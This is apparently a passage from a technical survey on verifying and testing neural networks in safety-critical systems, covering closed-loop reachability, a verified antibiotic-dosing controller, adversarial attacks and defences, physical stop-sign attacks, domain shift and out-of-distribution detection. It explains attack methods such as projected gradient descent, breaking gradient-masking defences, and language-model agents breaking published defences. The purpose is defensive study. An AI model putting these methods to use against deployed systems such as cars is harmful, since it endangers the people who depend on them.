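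The computed sets can grow much faster than the real uncertainty. Suppose a position x lies between −1 and 1, the controller outputs u = −x, and the plant moves to x + 0.5u. The true position halves at every step. But separate intervals for x and u ignore how u depends on x, just as separate intervals inside a network ignore how its values depend on each other, so the computed range grows by half at every step. After ten steps it runs from about −58 to 58, while the true position is within 0.001 of zero. Practical tools therefore use formulas to keep track of the dependence and split the starting set into smaller ones, much as verifiers do for a network alone.

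An annual comparison shows how far this works. In 2026 four tools attempted 12 control tasks, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe. These are some of the results:

| Task | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in about 3 seconds or less |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height and hold it | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
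| Keep a simplified aircraft's tilt and sideways drift within limits | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 10 s | CORA proved it for a smaller starting set |
| Obey a speed limit while docking a spacecraft | 40 s | No tool proved it |

The starting set matters as much as the verdict. For the pole, CORA was run with all four starting ranges cut to 40% of their length, leaving less than 3% of the original set. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor task only with starting ranges a hundred times smaller. In the docking task, simulated flights looked stable, but the sets CORA calculated grew too large to be useful. None of the controllers has more than about a thousand units or 12 inputs, and the list of solved tasks has hardly changed since 2025.

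A controller can be trained in a way that makes it easier to verify. For a robot that must steer around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the usual way, on single points, and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states.

A closed-loop proof also depends on the details of the plant model. Three tools proved that a controller updating its output every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into its target range. The fourth tool, immrax, can model only controllers that update continuously, and it found a violation.

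In another task, networks related to ACAS Xu advise an aircraft that is descending towards another about 130 feet below. The two must stay more than 100 feet apart in altitude for ten seconds. The outcome depends on which of the permitted accelerations the pilot chooses. If the pilot always chooses the middle one, the networks are safe at the two slower rates of descent and fail at the two faster ones. If the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together, only the slowest descent is safe.

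The failures at the faster rates may not be due to the networks. Under the task's equations, an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the other and sinks at 25.5 feet per second is within 100 feet of it after two seconds, even if it pulls up as hard as the task permits, so no advice could have met the requirement from that starting point.

### Standing in for the camera

The controllers in these tasks receive positions and speeds as numbers. A system with a camera has to estimate them from images, and no equation gives the image for each position, because the image also depends on light, weather and dirt on the lens.

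One solution is to generate the images with a second network, as in the competition benchmark about the distance to a vehicle ahead. Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso, Christopher Strong and Mykel Kochenderfer did this for a taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). They trained a generator to turn the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few numbers for other variation in the image, into a camera view of the runway. They then joined the generator to the controller to form one network with only a few inputs, which closed-loop tools could analyse. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre for every image the generator can produce.

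As in that benchmark, the proof is only as good as the generated images. The researchers therefore also measured how well the generator covered the plausible images, but such a measurement only tests a sample.

The other solution is to measure how wrong the perception network is and leave the images out of the proof. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, treat the network's estimate as the true value plus an error. They record many runs, divide the possible states into regions, and find the largest error in each region for each run. A statistical method called conformal prediction turns these figures into an error limit for each region. Reachability analysis then assumes the worst error within these limits at every step.

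The method divides an allowed probability of failure among the regions. If the total is 5% and there are three regions, for example, their limits may fail in 1%, 2% and 2% of runs. The chance that any of them fails during a run is at most 5%, so the calculated sets contain the whole run with at least 95% probability. Dividing by region helps because errors depend on where the system is. For example, estimates from a racing car's laser scanner are worst near a corner.

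Geng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that climbs a hill using blurred camera images. The calculated sets were about a fifth narrower than those from the best earlier method, which sets a separate limit for each moment in time, but the analysis took 256 hours instead of 48. They also showed that a one-tenth-scale racing car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls, while the earlier method gave 20.

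A 95% guarantee for each run is weak by safety standards. The pedestrian detector in the first section may miss at most one person in 10,000. To support a failure probability that small, conformal prediction needs at least 9,999 recorded runs, and more if that probability is split across several regions. The runs must also come from the same conditions and controller as later operation, and the equations for the plant must be correct.

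In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) address a change in operating conditions. They estimate a range for the probability of each perception error in each state, then calculate the lowest probability of safe operation that these ranges allow. In a new environment, they collect more runs and calculate how likely the error probabilities there are to lie within the original ranges. The result combines the two probabilities in a statement such as "we are 90% confident that at least 99% of runs are safe".

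The recommended overall confidence is the median over all states, because states with little data would otherwise lower it. But the median stays high as long as more than half of the states have high confidence, even if perception has become much worse in the few states where a mistake causes a collision.

A third design keeps the camera out of the safety decision. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes FEARL, a system for robots in which a large network interprets images and instructions and passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives distance or position readings and chooses the action. Engineers verify only the small network, for every list the large one could send, so the result holds even if the large network misreads the scene completely. Where verification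 fails, a runtime monitor checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

This works for rules about distance and position, such as "do not move forward when something is closer than half a metre". It would not help with SMIRK's task of braking only for pedestrians, because that task depends on what the object is.

### A worked case: dosing an antibiotic

Even with perfect arithmetic, plant equations and sensors, a proof covers only what its specification requires. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete example of getting from a property of a network to a claim about a whole system. Its network chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its blood concentration gets too high and fails to cure the infection if it stays too low. Every 12 hours the network receives the concentration and the patient's temperature, white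 blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. The goal is to prove that the concentration never exceeds a limit, however many doses the patient receives. Reachability analysis cannot prove this because it covers a fixed period.

The researchers use a standard simplified model in which the body is a single container. A time t after a dose D, the drug from that dose has the concentration

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

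where kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and removes the drug, and V is the volume it spreads through. The concentration rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is always the dose multiplied by a constant K, which depends only on the patient. If the concentration is c when the network chooses a dose f(c), it is therefore enough to prove that

c + K · f(c) ≤ the limit

for every c from zero up to the limit. Suppose the limit is 20 units, the current concentration is 14, and each 100 mg adds at most 1 unit. The network may then give up to 600 mg.

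This condition involves only one output and contains no powers or products of the network's inputs and outputs, so an ordinary verifier, Marabou, can check it. Induction extends the result to unlimited time. By the time of the next dose, every earlier dose has passed its peak, so the drug already present can only decline. If the rule holds at each dose, the total stays below the limit until the next one, and the same argument then applies to that dose. The researchers wrote this argument in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

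Sirman and colleagues state several limits. Rocq accepts Marabou's result without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. The method works only when somebody can find a simple condition on the network that implies the system is safe. They trained the network on data from 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats patients. They also had to rewrite the specification because Marabou could not handle one kind of inequality. In the new version, when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, the network must give a dose below a tiny threshold, which the proof counts as zero.

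The specification has larger gaps. It only limits overdoses, so a network that gave every patient almost none of the drug would pass, even though the infection would go untreated. The proof also assumes that each patient's constants are known. If the true volume V were 20% smaller than the value used, every dose would raise the concentration 25% more than the proof allows for. Finally, the model describes a drug taken by mouth, but hospitals give vancomycin into a vein for severe infections because the gut hardly absorbs it.

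The theorem's total concentration also leaves out any drug in the patient's blood at the start, although that drug affects the choice of the first dose. The total includes only the doses that the controller has given. The omission looks easy to repair, since the leftover drug also declines. Rocq could not have detected it because Rocq checks whether a theorem follows from the definitions, and people must decide whether those definitions describe a patient.

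## Experiments with disturbed, attacked and shifted inputs

Engineers can make or collect images that show fog, the effects of a dirty lens or the streets of a new city, run the network on them and count its mistakes, even though they cannot describe these conditions precisely enough for a proof. In an adversarial test, a program searches for the most damaging small change to each image. In a corruption test, a program adds noise, blur or artificial weather without taking the network into account. In a domain test, the images come from a place or device that was not in the training data, such as another hospital or camera.

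Adversarial tests measure a network's worst-case performance, which can be much worse than the average performance measured by corruption tests. Suppose a network's score for "pedestrian" is a weighted sum of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing each value by 8/255 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out. An attacker who chooses every direction to lower the score reduces it by 0.96. A network can therefore perform well on images with random noise and still fail on nearly every image under attack.

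### Searching for the worst change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as a maximisation:

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ that move no colour value by more than ε.

Here x is the image, y is its correct answer, θ is the network's weights and L is the loss. Finding the exact maximum is as hard as verification, so attack programs look for a large loss rather than the largest. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates the gradient, which shows for each colour value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. PGD then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any value that is more than ε from its original back to that limit, and repeats.

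Adversarial training builds on the same formula. It looks for the weights that make the worst-case loss as small as possible on average:

min over θ of the average, over all training pairs (x, y), of [max L(θ, x + δ, y)].

The program attacks each batch of training images and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions. Unlike certified training, this method gives no guarantee, because it uses only the changes the attack finds.

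To check whether PGD was missing changes that caused much higher loss, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses were nearly equal, and they conjectured that no other attack using gradients would do much better. Their network classified 46% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, a record at the time. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues note in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that a ten-step attack makes each round of training take nine times as much computation.

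### Defences that only looked strong

Many researchers proposed defences that needed less computation, but most failed once somebody designed an attack for them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven worked mainly by spoiling the gradient that PGD uses to choose its next step, although small changes to the input could still cause errors.

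Some of these defences cleaned up the image with a step that has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the step normally but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when they calculated the gradient, which is nearly true because a cleaned image resembles the original. For other defences, which altered the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven defences, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the last. The two remaining defences used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy, in line with their claim.

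Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of a spoiled gradient:

- A single large step does more damage than many small ones.
- Attacks that cannot use the gradient do better than attacks that can.
- Even unlimited changes to the image do not bring accuracy down to zero.
- Random guessing finds damaging changes that the gradient search missed.
- Raising ε does not make the attack more successful.

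Researchers began to treat the absence of the five signs of gradient obfuscation as proof of a sound defence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, point out that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence can show none of them and still be weak.

Adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, became the expected test, but they were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the later defences they examined, although nearly all the original papers had reported adaptive attacks. Those papers had commonly reused attacks that broke older defences without adapting them to the new one. Several had also combined the new defence with adversarial training and ended up with less robustness than adversarial training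 gives alone, because a network trained against a weak attack does not resist a strong one.

Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated is now less certain. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language models the code of published defences and asked them to break the defences. One agent succeeded on 13% of the real defences, and a stronger model on 21%. Much stronger models have appeared since those March 2025 results, so a supplier should no longer count on attacks being slow and expensive to design.

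### The RobustBench leaderboard

Papers' evaluations of their own defences had proved unreliable, so *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with one standard test, AutoAttack. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and one uses the network's outputs but no gradients. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. A stronger attack might still succeed, so the robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure.

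The organisers exclude networks without usable gradients, networks that behave randomly, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for every image, because a standard attack can fail on such networks even when they are not robust. This rules out randomised smoothing. They also invite adaptive attacks and publish the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained.

The top score on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 rose from 66.56% in 2021 to 75.28% in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), so an attacker can still defeat the leading defence on about a quarter of the pictures. None of the 98 entries is newer than 2024. The leading network classifies 93.6% of undisturbed pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best network without any defence. Losses are larger on harder image collections such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds in larger photographs.

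| Images and ε | Networks | Average robust accuracy | Average ordinary accuracy | Best undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 87.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 66.6% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 73.1% | 91.0% |

Part of the loss in ordinary accuracy comes from the older network designs that robustness researchers tend to use, rather than from the defence. When Bunzel compared each CIFAR-10 network with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the average loss fell from 12.0 to 7.6 percentage points.

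Most of the recent gain came from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues trained larger networks on 300 million artificial pictures and reached 74%. The current leader adds a step from *MeanSparse* (2024), which is applied after training and blocks small variations around each internal feature's average value, leaving an attacker less variation to exploit.

Scaling up will not raise robust accuracy much further. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to their results and predict that it will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with present methods would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. They also showed attacked pictures to people, who got about 90% right. In roughly one picture in ten, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted. RobustBench's organisers had taken ε from the literature, assuming that attacks within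 this limit would not change the correct label, but on these tiny pictures they evidently sometimes do.

### Signs, stickers and moving cars

A roadside attacker can alter the objects in front of a car's camera but cannot edit the pixels in its computer. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports an experiment with black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The target network misclassified the sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle.

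In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied that such patterns work only over a small range of distances, so an approaching car would soon identify the sign correctly. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which recounts the exchange, adds that Lu's group found then-current detectors unaffected by the stickered signs. The original attack targeted a classifier, which only has to name a sign, whereas a detector must also find the sign in a whole street scene.

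Later attacks targeted detectors, and researchers began to debate whether a missed detection changes what the car does. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed attacked stop signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4, measured how often four detectors found them, and used these rates to simulate a car with tracking, planning and braking. The most effective attack succeeded 71% of the time, but the car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour.

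The 71% is the average share of misses over nine ranges of distance. By the same calculation, the detector missed an untouched sign 66% of the time, because it found nothing beyond 20 metres, so the attack added only five percentage points. The detector has to find the sign before the car must brake, and at 30 miles an hour the car needs about 15 metres. Another of the detectors still found an attacked sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the braking distance, the share of runs with a violation rose by around 70 percentage points. The earlier attacks had failed because their designers did not take the car into account, as a better-informed attacker would.

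Attacking a real car is harder still because carmakers do not publish their networks. An attacker has to design the pattern on a substitute network, and it may not work on the car's own. The same group tested such attacks on four commercial models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect and two worked every time, whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6%.

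One likely reason is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. This protects against missed signs but makes false ones more dangerous, because an attack that hides a sign must succeed every time the car could detect it, while an attack that plants a false sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding a real sign each time would hide it from the car only 35% of the time, while a fake sign with a 10% chance of fooling the network each time would enter the memory 65% of the time.

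*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that the danger is overstated. It reasons that a car must handle an unseen stop sign anyway, because detectors miss some ordinary signs and vandals remove others. It also questions whether resisting invisible changes makes a network better if it then reads ordinary signs less well. The stop-sign argument is a good one for a second line of defence, but it treats an attack as one more random miss. The two attacks that worked every time would presumably work on every car with the same software, and drivers would pass the altered sign daily.

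The disagreement is unlikely to end without tests on complete vehicles. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites both Wang's negative result and an attack on the road surface that made a lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could react. It calls for tests on real hardware in which the car responds to its own camera. *AD²* (2026) notes that such tests are especially scarce for end-to-end driving systems, which are trained as a whole to drive from sensor data instead of passing results between separate modules.

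### Noise, blur and weather

Most disturbances are not caused by an attacker. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which was made by applying 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet test photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include sensor noise, motion blur, snow, frost, fog, changes of brightness and heavy image compression.

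For each corruption, the benchmark adds up a network's error rates at the five levels and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. This keeps difficult corruptions from dominating the average across corruptions. ResNet-50 makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs but 77% as many, on average, on corrupted ones. Its score is 66% for fog and 89% for frosted-glass blur. Progress on clean photographs carried over only partly to corrupted ones, and the extra errors that corruption causes hardly changed.

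An engineer cannot read a failure rate from these scores. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world, but the benchmark gives all 15 equal weight. A test of SMIRK, the pedestrian detector limited to clear daylight, would need a high weight for motion blur and none for snow. The weather is also simulated, so a program adds fog to a flat photograph without accounting for distance, whereas real fog hides a distant pedestrian more than a near one.

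The usual remedy is data augmentation, adding altered copies of the training images. Houben and colleagues distinguish changes that preserve the correct answer, such as cropping, rotating or recolouring, from methods that generate new images. Erasing random patches, for example, prepares a network for pedestrians half hidden behind parked cars. Someone has to check that each change preserves the answer, since mirroring a "keep left" sign turns it into "keep right". The survey also counts adversarial training as augmentation, although adversarial images need not resemble anything a camera would record.

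"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" asks researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, because the score is meant to indicate how a network handles unforeseen disturbances. A car maker that expects fog should train on it, but the network's fog score then no longer indicates how it will respond to smoke.

### Another city, hospital or camera

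A change of domain alters many things at once, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) separates two cases. In a diversity shift, the new images are of a kind missing from the training data, such as night scenes, but the relation between image and answer holds. In a correlation shift, a misleading clue that predicted the answer in the training data no longer does. For example, if a hospital scans its sickest patients with a portable machine, a network trained there may learn to recognise the machine's images instead of the disease, and do well until it is used at a hospital that scans everyone with portable machines.

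WILDS is a benchmark of ten real-world datasets with distribution shifts, including tissue slides, satellite images and photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that even methods that excel on artificial shifts still lose substantial accuracy on WILDS.

Researchers have developed many training methods for this problem, called domain generalisation methods, which train on several domains and try to keep only what the domains have in common. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with ordinary training, which pools all the images and minimises the average loss, and found that ordinary training did as well as the best specialised methods. The researchers used seven datasets, training on all domains but one and testing on the one left out. They gave every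 method the same 20 random trials to find good settings and repeated the entire study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training averaged 85.7% accuracy, against 84.5% for the best published result. This comparison favors ordinary training because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network than most earlier papers. Their comparison of methods under equal conditions is stronger evidence. They also found that many earlier papers did not explain how they had chosen their settings. Choosing the settings that work best on the test domain uses information that an engineer would not have before deploying a system in a new city.

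Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, offer an explanation based on a limit they derive for the error in an unseen domain. This limit depends on how well the network fits its training data and how complex a function it can represent. On this account, specialised methods help only to the extent that they balance these two factors better. Ordinary training can achieve the same balance if engineers restrict the network's complexity and choose the settings by leaving out one training domain at a time.

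Many vision systems are now built on large pretrained networks. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) describes versions of CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and texts, as among the most widely used bases. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that CLIP scores highly on the standard domain tests without any training on them. It also finds that the domains in these tests are not well separated, and suggests that CLIP's training data may already have contained similar pictures. If so, a test on sketches no longer measures how well the network handles unfamiliar images. The paper proposes a harder test with larger visual changes and different classes.

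Leaving out one domain at a time is still standard practice, as in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), but averages over a few domains can hide large differences between them. In the PACS result, accuracy was 97.8% on photographs and 78.0% on cartoons. The number of domains also limits what an engineer can claim. If a detector passes its test in five new cities chosen at random, the engineer can be 95% confident only that it would pass in at least 55% of cities, no matter how many images come from each city.

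### What carries over from one disturbance to another

Robustness to one kind of attack carries over only partly to others. Athalye and colleagues point out that training against small changes to every colour value gives limited protection under other measures of attack size, such as those that allow large changes to a few values. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between such measures for ten networks from RobustBench.

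Training a network on one type of corruption does little to help it with others. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite experiments in which networks trained on one type of blur still failed on other types, and training on several types slightly reduced performance. Larger changes to the training or design can help with more kinds of disturbance. In a companion test, Hendrycks and Dietterich showed networks short sequences in which a photograph slowly tilts, shifts or brightens, and counted how often the prediction changed. A defence against adversarial attacks that attackers had already broken still made the predictions considerably steadier.

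Such benefits are hard to predict, so a result for one disturbance is weak evidence about another. If a detector's operational design domain includes fog, worn signs and a replacement camera, its engineers need images for each condition and some that combine all three.

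## Experiments on detecting unfamiliar inputs

A car will eventually encounter something that its engineers neither included in the training images nor tested. Its network still assigns the input to one of the categories it was trained on, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to identify such inputs as they arrive, so that the system can respond more cautiously. In experiments, detectors often do well on images that look nothing like the training data, but much worse on new objects that resemble familiar ones.

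### A score and a threshold

A detector calculates a score for each input and flags the input as unfamiliar when the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold using familiar images alone, for example at the value that 95% of their scores fall below. They need unfamiliar images only to measure how many the detector flags.

Most scores use numbers that the network calculates anyway. Let z₁ to z_K be the outputs of the last layer, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

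p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

Let h be the list of values in the layer before, called features. In this table, a higher score means a less familiar input.

| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − (largest p_k) | How unsure the network is between its classes |
| Energy | −log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)) | How weak the outputs are overall |
| Mahalanobis distance | smallest (h − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_c) over all classes c | How far the features lie from the average of the closest class |
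| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖ | How far the features lie from those of the k-th closest training image |

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and the matrix C measures how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together.

Energy reflects the overall size of a network's outputs, while softmax depends only on the differences between them. Suppose a network with two classes outputs 10 and 5 for one image and 5 and 0 for another. Softmax gives the first class 99.3% both times, but the energies are about −10 and −5, so the second image counts as less familiar. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If features vary independently, a deviation of 2 adds 16 to the score when the feature's standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.25 when it is 4.

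Researchers usually compare detectors by two measures. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. This definition counts familiar images as the positives. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts unfamiliar images as the positives, so its false positives are familiar images wrongly flagged as unfamiliar. Engineers therefore have to check which error a published false-positive rate describes.

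A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar images. Suppose the scores of familiar images follow a bell curve, and those of unfamiliar images follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations. The AUROC is then 92%, but a threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar images catches only 64% of the unfamiliar ones.

### Training with outliers and modelling the data

The scores above work on a network that somebody has already trained. Outlier exposure changes the training by adding a second set of images, the outliers, which belong to none of the classes. The quantity to minimise becomes

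average of L(f(x), y) over familiar images + α · average of L(f(x′), u) over outliers,

where L is the usual loss, u gives every class the same probability, and α sets the weight of the second part. The network learns to spread its probability evenly when it sees an outlier.

This helps most when the outliers resemble what the detector will meet later. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, it raised the AUROC from 80.3% to 88.3% for unfamiliar objects similar to the outliers. On very different images, such as digits and textures, its AUROC was 81.4%, lower than that of several methods that used no outliers.

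In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for everything else that used cups and skyscrapers as examples. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. In their experiments, outlier exposure also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of familiar objects under changed conditions, because the network had learned to give low-confidence predictions on too many inputs.

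Another approach uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. It learns to rebuild training images well without using their labels, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests an unfamiliar input. SMIRK, the pedestrian detector described earlier, uses this check. Hodge and colleagues note that the check is less accurate for inputs near the edge of the training data.

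Other generative models estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution, so a low probability can be used to flag an image as unfamiliar. However, Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which such models gave unfamiliar images a higher probability than familiar ones. To see how this can happen, suppose a model treats the 3,072 colour values of a small picture as independent, each following a bell curve around mid-grey. The most probable picture is then plain grey, although the model would almost never produce anything like it.

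One reply is to check whether an image's probability is typical of the training images and raise an alarm if it is too low or too high. Li and colleagues object that researchers can define "typical" in several ways that give different results, and that the choice between them is arbitrary.

They also show that a better model of the familiar data can be a worse detector. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve around 0, and unfamiliar values follow the same curve around 2. The correct model rates values far from 0 in either direction as unfamiliar, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, rates larger values as less familiar and reaches 92%, the best possible for any detector in this example. A detector's performance therefore depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie, which can't be determined from familiar data alone.

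### Detection with vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images paired with text, can compare a picture with any phrase. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) describes two ways of using them as detectors without further training. MCM compares the picture with the name of each known class and scores it by the best match, much as the maximum softmax probability does. NegLabel also compares it with names of other things. A picture taken on the road that matches "mattress" better than "car" or "pedestrian", for example, is probably unfamiliar.

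In tests by Zhang and colleagues, CLIP was much better than an ordinary ImageNet network at detecting unfamiliar images that were very different from the familiar ones. Results were mixed for unfamiliar objects that looked similar to familiar ones. Hodge and colleagues cite a study in which CLIP detected such objects with over 90% accuracy, but the researchers had given it the names of the unfamiliar classes. Having those names makes detection easier, and a car may meet an object that nobody thought to list.

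The usual test for CLIP-based detectors, which *ΔEnergy* (2025) also uses, treats the 1,000 ImageNet classes as familiar and pictures of textures, wildlife and places as unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues class the textures and wildlife as easy cases. Hodge and colleagues warn, as critics of the domain tests do, that the model may have seen the supposedly unfamiliar images in training. *What Remains OOD?* points out that researchers using existing tests decide beforehand which data are unfamiliar and then compare detection methods, but not how well different pretrained models recognise the same concepts. *OODBench* (2026) tests the large vision-language models themselves on unfamiliar data selected by an automated procedure.

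Engineers could also ask such a model whether anything in the scene is unusual, but what it reports depends heavily on the question. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology cases that each contained a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. Both models reported it almost every time when asked for all significant findings.

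The effect was weaker in driving scenarios, and one of the seven models Shin tested reported hazards reliably whatever the task. In a test of 24 scenarios, a second model that was asked an open-ended question recovered every omitted finding. This suggests that a model should look for unexpected hazards as a separate task, not while tracking the car ahead.

### Benchmarks and changing rankings

OpenOOD v1.5 tests about 40 methods on four collections of familiar images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The unfamiliar images come from other collections, with overlapping classes removed. In many earlier papers, researchers tuned their detectors on the test images. OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate unfamiliar images for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test.

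The first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), already divided the unfamiliar images into near-OOD and far-OOD groups. Near-OOD images show new kinds of object in a familiar style, while far-OOD images also look different in other ways. For a network trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10, a photograph of a bottle is near-OOD and a handwritten digit is far-OOD. The distinction is hard to judge for ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the unfamiliar collections by how hard they were to detect. Near-OOD images are therefore harder than far-OOD ones on ImageNet partly because the groups were defined that way.

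*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to medicine, running 24 methods on networks that classify cells in tumour tissue, surgical instruments in gallbladder operations, and brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with the medical column averaged over the three tasks. The ASH method removes or simplifies most of a network's features before calculating the score, and ViM combines a feature-based score with energy.

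| Method | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | Medical, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 76.0 | 85.2 | 53.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 75.9 | 89.5 | 48.8 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.6 | 71.1 | 90.2 | 71.6 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.2 | 95.7 | 57.6 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 72.1 | 92.7 | 80.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 84.2 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 78.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 60.4 | 49.7 | 67.5 | 96.1 |

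The rankings almost reverse from one set of images to another. The many-layer Mahalanobis distance is no better than guessing on near-OOD ImageNet images but by far the best on medical ones. ASH ranks first on ImageNet but second to last on CIFAR-10. The network matters too, as ASH lost much of its advantage on ImageNet when Zhang and colleagues replaced the usual network with a vision transformer. A supplier that picks a detector from a public ranking therefore has little reason to expect the same result on its own images.

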